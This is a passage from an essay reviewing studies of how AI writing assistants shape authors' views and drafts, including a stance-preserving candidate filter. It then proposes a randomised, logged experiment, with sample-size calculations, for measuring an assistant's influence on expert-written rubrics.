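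Writing a first draft alone doesn't make people reject bad suggestions either. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had university students spend up to 20 minutes on a proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then made eight suggestions for each proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, for example, and another recommended irrelevant data. Students who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion took 65% of the flawed ones. They had already written their own version, and the page told them that AI content can include mistakes. (Nearly half of the students had used AI for their drafts too, so not all of them had really worked alone.)

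Requiring a reason for each decision worked better. The researchers randomly assigned 64 students to write a brief justification every time they accepted or rejected a suggestion, and this group accepted 41% of the flawed ones. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% in the other group, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with justifications and 121 without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion.

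Many of the reasons were thin. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Requiring reasons may have helped partly by slowing people down, but Tao and colleagues say their experiment can't identify the mechanism. It also tested only whether students spotted errors. A sound suggestion can still displace something more important, and nothing in the experiment suggests that justifications would prevent that. A team writing rubrics could ask experts a harder question, such as which criterion they would drop to make room for the suggested one, but nobody seems to have tried this.

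Some writers prefer to write before using AI for other reasons. In interviews about *PeerPen* (2026), an AI tool for people who reply to others in online mental health communities, participants felt more ownership of a response when they wrote it first and used the AI to revise it. One participant who had started from the AI's text felt like its editor and suggested writing first instead. This is a good reason to let people write first, but feeling ownership isn't evidence that the AI didn't influence them. In research by Bhat and colleagues, one participant (P7) felt in control of a post even though its subject had changed.

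Having the expert write first gives up much of the time that a draft or autocomplete would save, but it gives the team a record of what she thought before seeing any suggestions, which they couldn't get otherwise. If her first list contains "call an ambulance" and her final rubric doesn't, a reviewer can ask her why.

### Changing or removing the assistant

Telling a model to preserve the author's opinion may not be enough. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* tested this with 769 writers, who gave an AI their reasons as bullet points and received a full paragraph. Readers thought the writers' opinions were 7.4 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, in the AI's paragraphs than in the writers' own. With a 113-word instruction that described this problem and asked the model to preserve the writer's stance, the difference was 6.2 points, a reduction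 that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The researchers then built a filter from the readers' ratings in their main experiment. They trained two reward models, here meaning models that predict how a reader would rate a text. One predicts the stance, from 0 to 100, that readers will see in an AI paragraph. The other uses the writer's bullet points to predict the stance readers would see in the writer's own paragraph. For each request, the assistant generated ten candidate paragraphs, and the filter calculated

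δ = |a − 50| − |h − 50|

where a is the predicted stance of the candidate and h that of the writer's own text. A positive δ means that the candidate seems more extreme than the writer. The filter multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if it was positive and by 0.448 if it wasn't, because more writers objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. It then chose the candidate with the lowest result.

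Suppose the writer's own text would score 70. A candidate at 76 has a δ of 6 and a penalty of 4.1, while one at 62 has a δ of −8 and a penalty of 3.6. The filter picks the second, even though the first is closer to the writer's score. The formula also uses only the distance from neutral, so a candidate at 30 would count as a perfect match for this writer despite taking the opposite side. This should be rare when the AI is working from the writer's own reasons, but earlier experiments found that AI editing sometimes reverses a text's stance.

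The filter cut the distortion by about 55%, from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but it also made the AI's paragraphs less appealing to writers, who strictly preferred them to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. It also removed about 27% of the apparent gains in clarity and confidence, and 17% of the gain in knowledge. Readers tend to see a clear, confident writer as more opinionated, so it is hard to make writers seem less opinionated without making them seem less clear and confident too. A team that needs its experts' real views should probably accept that trade-off, though a company that sells writing software may not want to.

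This is the most promising change to an assistant so far, but it has two limits for rubrics. The researchers tested it on members of the public drafting political opinions, not on experts receiving suggestions. It also preserves only how strongly a text takes a side. A rubric can keep the right tone and still leave out the ambulance, and a filter that catches such omissions would need information about which topics the author meant to cover.

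Software can also wait until the author asks for a suggestion, which leaves the pauses free for thinking. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) tested such an editor on 176 people, who wrote an email without AI and then a proposal and a cover letter with it. Participants reported about 0.9 points less mental effort on the tasks with AI, and the quality of the texts was broadly similar. This gives a rough idea of what people lose when a team turns the assistant off, though the tasks themselves may need different amounts of effort. People also felt less ownership of the AI-assisted texts. Matching the suggestions to their style restored some of that feeling, but they then used more of the AI's text, so a tool that feels more personal could have more influence.

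Turning the assistant off during the first draft removes its suggestions when they seem to matter most. An AI can still comment on the finished text, as it did for ICLR peer reviewers, whose scores hardly changed. That trial and the skin diagnosis study are among the few tests of a suitable remedy on experts. Nobody appears to have tested warnings, labels, written justifications or stance-preserving filters on experts who write rubrics.

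### A test for a rubric-writing team

A team can measure the influence on its own experts by randomly switching the assistant on for some rubrics and off for others. It should first choose one type of criterion to count, because if it counts 20 types and reports whichever changed most, it will probably find a difference even if the assistant has no effect. AI-written rubrics tend to favour presentation, so the team might count criteria about length, headings or tone.

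For each question, two experts each write a rubric, and a random draw decides which of them uses the assistant. Comparing rubrics for the same question prevents easy or unusual questions from distorting the result. Each expert should use the assistant for about half of their questions, because some people write more about presentation than others.

The experiments with cell images reveal a weakness in this design. If experts learn the assistant's habits, their unaided rubrics will start to resemble their aided ones, and the test will underestimate the influence. To check for this, the team can have everyone write a few rubrics before the assistant is available. If the unaided rubrics written later contain more presentation criteria than the early ones, some of the influence has probably carried over. It won't necessarily carry over, since the teaching assistants in Lu and colleagues' study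 went back to their old way of commenting when the AI was gone.

The team also has to make sure that experts assigned to write without AI suggestions don't use them. At ICML, some reviewers used AI despite a complete ban. The team should disable suggestions in the browser and email as well as in the rubric editor, and afterwards ask the experts anonymously what they used. It should still compare the rubrics by assigned condition, because moving experts who broke the rule to the other group would make the groups no longer random.

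The software should log every suggestion it shows, what the expert had typed by then, how long the suggestion stayed on screen, and what the expert did with it. A log of only accepted text would miss any influence the suggestions have on what experts type themselves.

The logs are more useful if the software also generates suggestions during the unaided tasks and stores them without showing them. Suppose 35% of the suggestions experts saw match a criterion in the final rubric, and 20% of the hidden ones do. The 20% shows how often experts and the assistant would have had the same idea anyway. These coincidental matches are the main difficulty in interpreting ordinary logs. The comparison is cleanest for the first suggestion in each rubric, because earlier suggestions may have changed the text that later ones depend on.

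Graders who don't know which rubrics had AI help should then sort the criteria into types. They should see the criteria one at a time, in random order and in the same format. AI phrasing may still reveal the source of some criteria, so the team can ask the graders to guess each criterion's source and check whether they do much better than chance. The team shouldn't use the assistant's own model for the sorting, since its sorting may reflect the same standard for a good criterion as the assistant's suggestions.

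#### How many rubrics?

Suppose that 20% of criteria concern presentation without the assistant, and the team wants to detect a rise to 30%. It uses the customary 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if there is one. If all the criteria were independent, the number needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

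where p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.3. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. This gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 criteria per group.

Criteria in the same rubric aren't independent, because an expert who has written one about tone may well write another. If each rubric has m criteria with a correlation of r between them, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r, the same factor that reduces the value of judges who share their errors. For 12 criteria and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so the team needs about 610 criteria per group, or 51 rubrics.

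All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has published the share of presentation criteria in experts' unaided rubrics or the correlation within a rubric, so a team would have to estimate both from rubrics it already has. The table shows how much the answer depends on these two values, with 12 criteria per rubric.

| Change to detect | Correlation within a rubric | Criteria per group | Rubrics per group |
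|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 0 | 290 | 25 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.1 | 610 | 51 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.3 | 1,250 | 104 |
| 20% to 25% | 0.1 | 2,290 | 191 |
| 30% to 25% | 0.1 | 2,620 | 219 |

The last row is for testing a remedy. If the assistant raises the share from 20% to 30% and a remedy removes half of that rise, the team needs more than four times as many rubrics to detect the improvement as to detect the original rise. Most teams could collect enough rubrics to find out whether their assistant has a large influence, but not to find out which of two remedies works slightly better.

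A test that finds no difference may still have missed a real effect. With 51 rubrics per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so the assistant could still be raising the share of presentation criteria from 20% to nearly 27%. The formula also doesn't account for differences in how strongly experts respond to the assistant. If only four people write all 102 rubrics, the result may not apply to the next person the team hires.

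A difference between the groups shows that the assistant influenced the rubrics, but not that it made them worse. To find out which rubrics are better, the team can ask other experts to rank several answers to each question without a rubric, then check which of the question's two rubrics produces a ranking closer to theirs. These experts must work without the assistant so that it doesn't influence their rankings too. The test requires 51 more rubrics than the team would otherwise need, plus time from the graders and these experts.
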